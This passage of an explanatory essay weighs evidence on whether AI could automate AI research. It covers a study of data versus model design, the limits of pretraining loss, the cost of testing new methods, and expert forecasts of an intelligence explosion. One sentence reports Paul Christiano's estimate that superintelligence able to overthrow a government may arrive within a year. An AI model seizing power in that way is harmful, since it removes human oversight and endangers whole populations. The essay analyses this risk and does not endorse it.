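Patel answers with a study he paid for, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples, which takes skill in machine learning but no expertise in other fields. This makes it more plausible that AI could automate the work. But the study doesn't show that the same methods would produce good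 training data for jobs in which results are slow or hard to judge.

Pretraining loss is also a weaker guide than Patel suggests, because it doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. An AI system that worked only on lowering this loss would have missed reasoning models, one of the largest advances of recent years.

The sceptics' case is also stronger because ideas can be harder to test in AI research than in mathematics. A model working on mathematics can try thousands of arguments, and a computer can check the best one within a day, but a new training method has to be tested in a training run. Small runs need few chips, but some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. So even if AI research has equally good scores, it may need many more chips to obtain each one. Patel's comparison is most convincing for work such as speeding up code, where a test takes minutes,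 and least convincing for changes that can only be tested on a full-sized model.

### Forecasts

Expectations for the next few years differ widely. In a February 2026 METR note, Kwa described a simple eight-parameter model that predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. After the assessment of Anthropic, Mowshowitz quoted Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. Cotra goes furthest, writing that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

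The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that faster research keeps producing faster research, as it does in the model when a is larger than b. One year of faster progress can't establish this, particularly if it started for other reasons.

Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 for a gradual takeoff, gives about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will arrive within a year. This could still fit his earlier view, because the takeoff he described was smooth but very fast. He therefore sees a substantial chance that governments will have only months to prepare.

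Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%. The researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20% and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He made these forecasts in a debate on 27 November that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Even Erdil's figure is about four times the 5% chance that Sempere's base rate implied for a large jump in AI over a whole decade. But the forecasts are of different events, because an explosion can be continuous and Sempere was estimating the chance of a discontinuity. Sempere's base rate also comes from ships and telegraphs, so it can't account for a technology that helps to improve itself.

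The next year should provide better evidence. If Anthropic's pace rises from double its old rate to three or four times that rate, while its computing power grows no faster than before, Kokotajlo's forecast will look much stronger. If the pace stays near double despite better AI researchers, ideas are probably getting harder to find about as fast as AI gets better at finding them. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its speed within weeks. That analysis would help settle this only if it separated software gains from gains due to extra chips, and the company has so far been least willing to share that kind of detail.
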